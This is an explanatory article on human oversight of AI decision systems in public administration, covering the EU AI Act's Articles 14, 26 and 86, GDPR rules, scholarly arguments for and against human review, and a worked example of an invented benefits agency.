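# Human oversight of AI systems: why it is required, what its rules must specify, and how public authorities can organise it

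## What is human oversight of an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system is the task of watching the system in use, judging its outputs and stepping in to prevent harm. The person assigned this task is called the overseer. Oversight matters most where an output can deprive someone of money, liberty or legal status, so much of the debate concerns public authorities, which use such systems to assess benefit claims or estimate who will reoffend. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, those in the categories subject to its strictest duties.

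*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's text, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Simpler software that follows fixed rules can also need oversight, because a wrong rule, like a wrong prediction, can lead to someone being refused a benefit. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, deliberately includes such software in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

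Article 3 also names two organisations. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. A public authority can be either, or both if it commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name. The deployer appoints the overseer, who is always a human being. The provider therefore decides what an overseer can see and stop, while the deployer decides who does the job and how much time and authority that person has.

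### Overseeing a system and using one

Human oversight of an AI system begins when an organisation gives somebody the job. A person who doubts a chatbot's answer is using the tool with care, but that alone is not oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate, so an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. They monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if harms become rarer or less severe.

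The same framework separates a task layer, where the AI system works alone or helps people with their work, from an oversight layer, where people watch over that work. In its hospital example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The emergency clinicians who read the scans with the tool's help belong to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift in the tool's performance belong to the oversight layer. Gaube and colleagues also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a single patient as performing oversight. The distinction therefore depends on whether a person's task is to check the system or to do other work with its help, rather than on their job title.

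### An invented example: the benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month. An AI system recommends granting or refusing each one, and 5% of its recommendations are wrong. A caseworker has six minutes per claim. The agency and figures are hypothetical.

On these figures, 500 of the system's 10,000 recommendations each month are wrong, and caseworkers spend 1,000 hours checking them all. A caseworker who checks ten claims an hour sees a wrong recommendation about once every two hours, and nothing distinguishes it from the correct ones.

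An override is a decision by a caseworker responsible for oversight to reject or change a recommendation. Two rates describe how well caseworkers use overrides. The detection rate is the share of the 500 wrong recommendations that they correct. The false override rate is the share of the 9,500 correct recommendations that they wrongly change. Because most recommendations are correct, a false override rate of 5% would add 475 errors, nearly as many as the system itself made.

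### One case or many

In case review, a person examines one output, before or after it takes effect. For example, a caseworker may compare a recommendation with the claimant's documents. System monitoring means watching the system's behaviour across many cases to find faults and patterns, such as when an analyst compares refusal rates between offices or groups of claimants.

Suppose the system misreads the income of self-employed people, and this causes 100 of the 500 errors. If seven caseworkers share the claims, each gets about 14 of these errors a month among more than 1,400 claims. Each may correct a few without suspecting a common cause. An analyst who sorts the month's overrides by type of income has a much better chance of finding the cause, but this helps people the agency has already refused only if it reopens their claims.

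The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least two further layers. In systemic oversight, people such as developers track results over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

### Gates and switches

An organisation also has to decide what happens when the overseer does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies the overseer's role on this basis. The role is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without the overseer, whose act is then part of the decision. It is corrective if the process produces a decision by default but the overseer can prevent, change or override it.

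The benefits agency could require a caseworker's signature on every decision, or it could let each recommendation take effect after two days unless a caseworker objects. Both designs could use the same screen and the same caseworker. But when half the office is off sick, the signature rule creates a backlog, while the objection rule lets decisions take effect unchecked. An established scale of automation levels places the two designs at levels 5 and 6, which suggests that the second is only slightly more automatic. Baum and Laux object that the person plays a different kind of causal role in each.

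Corrective roles also differ in timing. Baum and Laux call a role synchronous if the person can still change the decision at hand, and asynchronous if a later review can change only future decisions. In an anticipatory role, the person sets limits in advance and revises them in the light of experience. (A limit that nobody can revisit is just design.)

| Arrangement in the agency | If the person does nothing | Role | Usual phrase |
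|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker must sign each decision | The claim waits | Constitutive | In the loop |
| A caseworker has two days to object | The recommendation takes effect | Corrective, synchronous | On the loop |
| An analyst audits past decisions weekly | The fault carries on into new claims | Corrective, asynchronous | On the loop |
| A manager bars the system from refusing certain claims, and revises the list | The system runs within the old limits | Corrective, anticipatory | On the loop, or close to "in command" |

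A human's role can differ between parts of the same process. A caseworker may have to sign the decision on a claim before it can take effect, but have no part in producing the system's recommendation.

The phrases in the last column are older than this taxonomy, and people use them loosely. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission set up, made three of them standard in European policy. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, explains "human in the loop" as a process that a person must actively complete, "human on the loop" as ongoing monitoring of an automated process, and "human in command" as high-level control over whether and how to use the system. These definitions fit the table. The guidelines' own wording, as reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, fits less well because "in the loop"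 there refers to a capability for human intervention in every decision, and in the table someone who is merely able to intervene is a switch. A procurement document that promises "a human in the loop" may therefore mean that a person must sign off on each decision or only that a person can veto it, and the buyer should ask which.

Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight in the legal sense is always corrective. On their account, a person who must click "approve" on every claim is a component of the process and does not become an overseer by clicking. An overseer must be systematically prepared and able to monitor and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. The In Principle commentary, by contrast, treats the person in the loop as the most demanding model of oversight.

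The disagreement is smaller in practice than it looks, because Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, such as a caseworker who signs decisions and is also assigned to catch the system's errors. They worry that someone whose work keeps the process moving can lose the distance needed to judge it, and this practical concern matters more than the dispute about the word. Where an organisation cannot avoid combining the roles, they recommend an independent overseer at another level, or a design that shows the caseworker where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

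### When decision support becomes automatic

Decision support is the use of a system that recommends or scores while a person formally decides. The agency with the signature rule is an example. If every caseworker there accepts every recommendation, the signatures affect only the record of who decided, and all 500 wrong recommendations become wrong decisions, just as they would if the system decided alone.

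Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, examined a European rule on decisions "based solely" on automated processing. He concluded that the rule can cover a decision formally made by a person if nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reaches the same view because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to presume that the decision is automated and to oversee the system as if it were acting alone.

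Frequent agreement is by itself weak evidence of rubber-stamping. A faultless caseworker in the invented agency would agree with 95% of the recommendations, because 95% are right. A rubber-stamper would differ only on the other 500 claims, by accepting wrong recommendations that the faultless caseworker would reject. Baum and Laux make the related point that an overseer who watches and lets an output pass has still contributed something if they would have stopped a defective one.

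Lack of time can make human oversight ineffective, however competent and well-intentioned the reviewer is. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes a hypothetical official who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which would mean reading 21 pages a minute. An official with six minutes to review a 30-page benefit claim would still have only twelve seconds a page, including time to think.

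### Where the idea came from

The classic account of why watching a machine is hard, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates modern AI and concerns process plants and flight decks. Designers there regarded the human operator as unreliable and automated whatever they could. The operator was left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody had worked out how to automate, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

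Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the abilities this duty calls for. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. They also need a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but someone called in suddenly doesn't have time to do this. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

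Monitoring is also hard to sustain. Bainbridge, citing earlier experiments on vigilance, noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when they fail. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

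The deepest irony is that an organisation installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task, there is no good reason to prefer it when the operator and the machine disagree. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. The available remedies were partial, such as a period of hands-on control in each shift or practice on simulators. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

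Only some of these problems carry over to a benefits office. The half-hour limit does not apply directly, because a caseworker handles each claim instead of watching a steady dial. The loss of skill plausibly does apply, since a caseworker who has only ever checked recommendations may never learn to assess a claim from scratch. Whether the problem of judgement applies depends on what information the caseworker has. A caseworker who sees only the data that the system has already processed is in the same position as Bainbridge's operator, but one who can telephone the claimant, or read a letter that the system never received, has independent grounds for disagreeing.

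Data protection law came to human oversight through a concern with power and responsibility. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the European rule to a French act of 1978, which followed a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's data on each citizen under a single identifier. French legislators feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". They banned fully automated decisions by public and private bodies, and in the courts they banned even decision support. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a weaker version of the rule to the member states, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is its successor. Bygrave recounts that the European Commission was already warning, while the Directive was in preparation, that officials might give too much weight to a computer's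 seemingly objective result.

The 2019 guidelines then made human agency and oversight a general requirement for trustworthy AI, and the AI Act drew on them. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, names automation bias explicitly. The provision applies to most high-risk uses in public administration from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

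## Why is human oversight treated as an ethical requirement?

The ethical codes that call for human oversight give different reasons for it. The 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's expert group start from respect for human autonomy. The AI Act's preamble restates their principle that an AI system should be "a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy" and that humans should be able to control and oversee it (quoted in In Principle). UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) puts more weight on responsibility, which must always be attributable to a person or an existing legal entity. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that the AI Act itself does not give human autonomy as the purpose of oversight. Under Article 14, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

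The reason for requiring human oversight determines what counts as success. When harm occurs, oversight meant to prevent it has failed, but oversight meant to ensure that somebody can answer for it may have worked as intended.

### Preventing harm

AI systems make mistakes, and a person who reviews the output may catch them before they harm anyone. This argument assumes that people and machines fail in different ways. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in *Humans in the Loop* that people are better at judging a case in context, while algorithms can consider more factors and treat like cases alike. A person might therefore correct plain factual errors, biased outputs, and outputs that are sensible in general but wrong for the individual.

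Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without any official's involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, so human review may not explain all of this difference, and the error rate was still high even with a reviewer.

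Huq (2020) makes the main objection in *A Right to a Human Decision*. A reviewer corrects some errors and adds others, so what matters is the total number of errors. In the invented benefits agency, where 5% of recommendations are wrong, correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so checking reduces errors only if a caseworker is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. A caseworker who catches half of the wrong recommendations must therefore override fewer than 2.6% of the correct ones. If the provider improves the system until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the caseworker must be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong one. An agency may reasonably accept several wrongful grants to avoid one wrongful refusal, which changes the calculation, but it is still harder for a reviewer to improve on a more accurate system.

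Huq's main example is American sentencing. Federal guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm, bound judges until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. These disparities may not be errors, since a judge may have a good reason to depart from a guideline, but Huq doubts that such reasons explain the increase. He also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate.

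He would rather improve the system itself. Where a machine is suited to the decision, he suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that avoids flawed training data and meets common industry standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the idea as a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them, and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that the flaws of human judgement do not settle whether machines should decide, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that a comparison of error rates leaves out.

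Huq rejects routine review of individual decisions, but accepts audits and other checks on the system as a whole. These checks are also human oversight, because someone has to find out whether the system is well calibrated. In Michigan, an audit established the error rate, but only after the agency had taken people's money.

### Judged by a machine alone

Some people object to letting a machine, even an accurate one, make a serious decision about a person. Crootof and colleagues trace part of this objection to Bygrave, who feared that people's recorded data, their "data shadows", would displace the people themselves. On this view, an automated decision treats a person as an object.

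Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument that human involvement shows respect for the person affected by a decision. In the strong version, a human's presence is itself a mark of respect. In the weak version, respect comes from what the human does, such as listening to the person's circumstances or letting them contest the result.

A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that bureaucracies have enormous power and owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can grasp what a prison term or the loss of benefits is like. Citing the American case *Morgan v. United States*, the review adds that whoever hears the case must also decide it, so an official who only gathers data for a machine would not be enough. A democratic version of the argument is that an official who refuses a claim could one day lose their job and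 have to make a claim themselves, whereas a machine will never be in the claimant's position.

Huq doubts that human contact has this effect. In a busy welfare office, an official with power over a claimant may judge them hastily and in public, without knowing them, and may simply dislike them. Claimants already face stigma, and an impersonal system might spare them some humiliation. He also finds "dignity" too vague to settle the question without a fuller moral theory to define it. The wish for a human decision-maker may be a habit that the next generation will not share.

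These points count heavily against the strong version, since a rude official is no more respectful than a form. They count less against the weak version, because someone who wants to explain why they missed an appointment needs a listener with the power to act on the explanation. But the weak version supports a different arrangement from the one in the invented agency, where the claimant gets no hearing because the caseworker spends six minutes looking at a file and never communicates with them.

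Autonomy raises a similar difficulty, because oversight can preserve the overseer's autonomy without protecting the claimant's. In Principle reads the 2019 guidelines as making humans the final arbiters of how AI systems are used. That leaves power with officials, while the claimant may not even know that a system was involved. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, therefore argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, a personal essay by a British government scientific adviser, likewise counts notice, reasons, challenge and redress as part of the system to be designed. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines the motives for the right in its title, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". He would instead foster human agency by involving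 people before, after and above the loop, including through better ways to contest decisions.

### Someone to answer for it

An AI system cannot pay compensation or lose its job, so somebody else has to answer for what it does. Corrêa and colleagues connect this with two purposes of legal liability: compensating victims and deterring people from causing harm. An AI system has no legal personality, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it. Appointing an overseer makes it easier to identify a person who is liable.

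Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what must be true for such a person to be genuinely responsible. They start from autonomous weapons but intend their account to cover other systems too. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because someone may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

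Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour should change accordingly. The philosophers illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

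A benefits system could fail in the same way. Suppose people who hid income in the past often sent their documents late, and the system has learned to refuse anyone whose documents are late. It would then refuse an honest claimant whose documents were late because she was in hospital. An analyst could look for this fault by changing only the date the documents arrived and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

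Tracing requires that at least one person who helps to design or use the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. In one military example, nobody meets both parts of this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The benefits agency has the same gap if the provider's engineers know that the system misreads self-employed people's income but the caseworkers who sign the decisions do not.

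Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. Responsibility can rest on an earlier choice, as a drunk driver's rests on the decision to drink. Road planners might keep a self-driving car under meaningful control by giving it a lane separate from the cyclists it cannot handle safely. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both. People can also dispute whose reasons count. A system might respond to a minister's wish to cut spending but not to what the legislature meant claimants to receive.

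The practical danger is that an organisation will name a responsible person without giving that person control. The researcher M.C. Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human absorbs the blame, which Crootof and colleagues quote Elish as saying protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The people who designed, bought and deployed the system also escape blame.

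Their most striking case is the collision of the American destroyer McCain, which killed ten sailors. The navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering control without realising it. A notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed the mix-up. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. A caseworker who signs an AI system's recommendations without knowing its faults is in a similar position to the captain, although the ship's system was not modern AI.

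Crootof and colleagues accept that overseers may fairly be held liable if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A doctor who treats a system's advice as one consideration among several could meet that test. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article on liability for AI products, proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, which would put pressure on those who can change the product. Corrêa and colleagues see a related problem in the AI Act. It does not explicitly require organisational oversight measures, so a disproportionate burden may fall on the individual overseer, whom they call the last and weakest link in the chain.

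### Reasons from an official

Many lawyers hold that when a public authority takes something from a person, an official must exercise judgement and explain the result. Explaining the decision shows respect for the person and limits arbitrary power. It also helps a claimant who has been refused decide whether and how to contest the refusal.

Until recently, a written explanation was fair evidence that somebody had thought about the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada that weakens this inference. An AI system would read hearing transcripts and documents in unemployment benefit disputes and recommend approving, denying or modifying each claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and, if satisfied, sign and issue the decision. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the state's employment department would investigate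 the discrepancy. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would receive reasons signed by an official either way, but the referee would have had little time to form a view of the case and would have found it much easier to agree than to disagree.

Huq offers two objections to the general argument. First, public bodies often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and a duty to explain every action would bring government to a halt. Second, automated decisions also have reasons, because designers choose the system's aims and data in advance. Reasons fixed in code may be harder to tamper with than those an official writes afterwards.

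The second objection is only partly convincing. A designer's reasons may explain why the system considers a claimant's income, but not why it classed this claimant as earning too much. Crootof and colleagues hold that the person in the loop should ideally understand, interpret and explain the grounds of the recommendation, which they say French administrative law requires. Otherwise the explanation is little more than a rationalisation. They also report a 2021 study in which people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though the origin of the data mattered far more than who or what decided. Even if a human signature makes a bad decision look legitimate, it does not help the claimant.

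Huq concedes that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or other normative component, and he thinks many legal questions have one. For example, whether a benefit claimant's income is below a fixed limit is mostly a question of fact, but whether they had "good cause" to leave a job also requires a judgement about what one can reasonably expect of people. The case for an official's judgement is much stronger for the second question, though one claim may raise both.

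### Cases that no rule foresaw

Rules and statistical models deal with types of case, and some people do not fit them. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical system that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust the estimate.

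Corrêa and colleagues count this as one of three ways oversight serves fairness. An overseer may correct bias against a group, make somebody accountable, or bring empathy to a case. In their example of empathy, a teacher asks why a pupil keeps doing badly and learns that the pupil is caring for siblings at home. A system that applied the same standard to everyone would penalise the pupil, while the teacher can extend a deadline or arrange support. Fairness in this sense means attending to people's circumstances. It can conflict with fairness as non-discrimination, which means treating people equally, because an official with room for sympathy may feel more of it for people like themselves.

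Corrêa and colleagues regard human oversight as a crucial part of AI governance, though they accept that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They find that the AI Act supports oversight only partially. The provider identifies the technical measures for oversight but may know little about the people on whom a deployer will use the system. The Act does not explicitly require the provider and deployer to work out suitable measures together before the system is first used.

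The best-known example used to argue for individual review is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check. She was refused federal housing assistance until an official looked into the result and found that the system had flagged her in error. Huq replies that some people whom the system has correctly refused, his "Elizabeth Taylors", will also appeal and persuade the reviewer, perhaps at the expense of someone in greater need. Wealth, education or social class may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. If the system lacks relevant information, Huq argues, the remedy is to add it for everybody.

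He also argues that many legal rules contain a closed list of relevant facts, so unexpected circumstances make no difference. This is true of some rules, but it does not refute Taylor's argument. Even when a rule settles which facts matter, the agency's records of those facts may be wrong, and the person concerned is often the first to know. His objection about who appeals is harder to answer. It suggests that an agency should look for unusual cases itself instead of waiting for confident claimants to complain.

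Huq allows one narrower argument for individual evidence, which he explains with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who sees a blue screen has evidence that depends on its colour at that moment. The absent owner, who knows only the proportion, would believe the screen was blue whether it was or not. Evidence that people like the claimant often commit fraud is like the owner's knowledge of the proportion. It may be good enough for deciding whose file to examine, but a penalty based on it would not depend on what the claimant did, and so could not deter fraud. Huq does not think this justifies a general right to a human decision, partly because public bodies use machine learning mostly to make predictions. The argument does give an agency reason to examine individual evidence before it accuses anyone.

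### Nine roles for a human

Policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely say what that person is for. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles, which can overlap. Some of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, and a regulator may want a person in the process even if it performs somewhat worse as a result. The right-hand column below lists what each role might require in the invented benefits agency.

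| Role | What the person is there to do | What the agency's rules would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong, unsuitable or biased outputs | Time, independent evidence and power to override |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A shutdown procedure and regular practice in deciding claims by hand |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Access to the grounds of the recommendation, and a duty to write the reasons personally |
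| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | A chance for the claimant to speak to whoever decides |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Liability limited to what the person could know and change |
| Stand-in | Show that the authority has done something | Proof that the person also performs a useful role |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A waiting period or a daily limit on decisions |
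| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | A staffing guarantee |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | Training, and time to answer questions |

A rule that supports one role of human oversight may do nothing for another. A daily limit on decisions slows the agency down but doesn't give the caseworker any evidence beyond the file. A staffing guarantee keeps caseworkers employed even if they approve every recommendation. A rule can also help with one role and interfere with another. For example, caseworkers who must hear every claimant in person may treat them with more respect, but may also be persuaded to change correct recommendations more often.

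Crootof and colleagues call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker adds a person because machines handle context badly and people are better at it. But this creates new work that people do poorly, such as watching a system for long periods. The whole arrangement needs designing, including the screen, the workload and the organisation around the person.

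### Humanwashing

Because human oversight can involve many roles, it is easy to advertise one and supply another. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that mentions a human to make a system look as good as possible. They argue that "human in the loop" suggests safety but leaves unclear what the person sees, when they can act, and whether their action has any effect.

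They object partly to the metaphor of a human "in the loop". Robotics has a real loop, in which sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a human can join the circuit. A decision on a benefit claim does not normally return to the sources of its information in this way. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. The phrase can therefore suggest control when the person only receives information.

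Wilson and colleagues also see a legal incentive to include a human in decisions. Some GDPR protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may try to avoid them by pointing to a human. Wilson and colleagues discuss a criticism by Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, that oversight policies can legitimise flawed systems in government. If so, a useless overseer is worse than none, because an agency might not have risked using the system without one.

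They think careful design could combine the strengths of people and machines, but they ask anyone who claims a benefit from the human's presence to say what it is and give evidence for it. A committee of the British Parliament took a similar position in September 2026. According to Crick, its members wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement, and that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

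Evidence for the benefits of human oversight is easiest to gather when the claimed benefit is fewer errors, because an agency can count them. Claims about dignity or responsibility are harder to support, but an agency can still check whether claimants got a hearing, whether the official wrote the reasons, and whether the person it holds responsible had the power to change the result.

### If overseers miss the errors

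Suppose the caseworkers in the invented agency correct only 50 of the 500 wrong recommendations each month. Preventing harm is then a weak reason to keep them checking every claim, although an analyst may still find faults that affect many cases. The argument from fairness between groups is weaker too, because caseworkers cannot correct a bias unless they notice its effects. The argument from unforeseen cases also depends on someone recognising that a claimant is an exception.

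Accountability depends more on whether the caseworkers had a fair chance to catch errors than on how many they caught. If six minutes was never enough, it makes more sense to hold the manager who set the limit responsible than the caseworker who signed.

So far as the arguments from dignity and from reasoned judgement succeed, they would apply even to a system that made no errors. They justify giving the person affected a hearing, an explanation by someone who has considered the case, and a real chance to change the outcome, but not paying a caseworker to look at a screen for six minutes and click "approve".

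## What does the law require, and what does it leave open?

Two laws govern human oversight in the European Union. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them, and it requires deployers to appoint the overseers. The GDPR restricts significant decisions made without real human involvement. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. In the United States, federal agencies must follow a White House memorandum. None of these rules specifies how many errors an overseer must catch or how long a check must take.

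### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The Act does not define "effectively". A benefits system that gave caseworkers no way to reject a recommendation would clearly fail. It is much less clear whether a system fails if caseworkers can reject recommendations but hardly ever notice the wrong ones.

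Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. In the European Commission's current text, oversight matters "in particular" for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Because oversight supplements these requirements, a provider cannot excuse a badly trained system by saying that caseworkers will correct it.

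Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The provider builds some measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Either kind may be enough. In the invented benefits agency, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows which documents led to a recommendation, and a measure left to the agency might be a second reading of every refusal. The provider has to identify both measures before it sells the system.

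Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers have them, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean in the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Caseworkers know that the system often misreads self-employed people's income |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Caseworkers know that they may agree with a recommendation too readily |
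| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Caseworkers know whether a score of 80 is a probability or a rank among claims |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A caseworker can grant a claim that the system recommended refusing |
| (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar | A manager can switch off the recommendations and return to manual decisions |

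Paragraph 4 requires that caseworkers be able to override the system, but it does not oblige them to do so. The five abilities it lists also depend on one another. A caseworker who can override the system but does not know where it tends to fail has little idea when to override it. The point about automation bias is the weakest of the five because it concerns only awareness. A caseworker can know that people tend to over-rely on machines and still do so when tired or rushed.

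Paragraph 5 is more exact, but covers only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. A gate that only checks whether a traveller matches their own passport is not covered. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person missed half of the false matches, a quarter would get past both if their misses were independent, but half would if the second person simply followed the first. The word "separately" suggests that the legislators wanted two independent checks, but they did not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. According to the Act's preamble, one of the two may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record the checks.

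The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the safeguard where people may need it most. A police force cannot drop the second check on its own initiative, because the judgement that it is disproportionate has to come from legislation.

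### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* contains most of the deployer's duties. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An agency would fall short if its overseers had no training or needed a manager's permission for every override. "Support" could well include enough time, although the Article does not mention time. The Article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The six minutes per claim in the invented agency are therefore the agency's own choice, at least to begin with.

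The duty to train overseers matters more now that the general duty on AI literacy has become weaker. Article 4 of the Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended that article, and since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

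Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates, following the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the public authority that supervises the market. This could apply to the agency whose analyst discovers that the system misreads self-employed people's income. A public authority must also check that the system is in the EU's database, and may not use it if it is not. People have a right to know when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

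Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An agency that kept its logs for only six months might have none left when a claimant contested a refusal after eight months.

A company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether, and how far, public authorities can be fined. A benefits agency may therefore be fined for using untrained overseers in one country but not in another.

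### An explanation for the person affected

Articles 14 and 26 give the claimant no say in how oversight works. Article 86 gives people subject to certain decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list of sensitive uses (systems for critical infrastructure are excepted), has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

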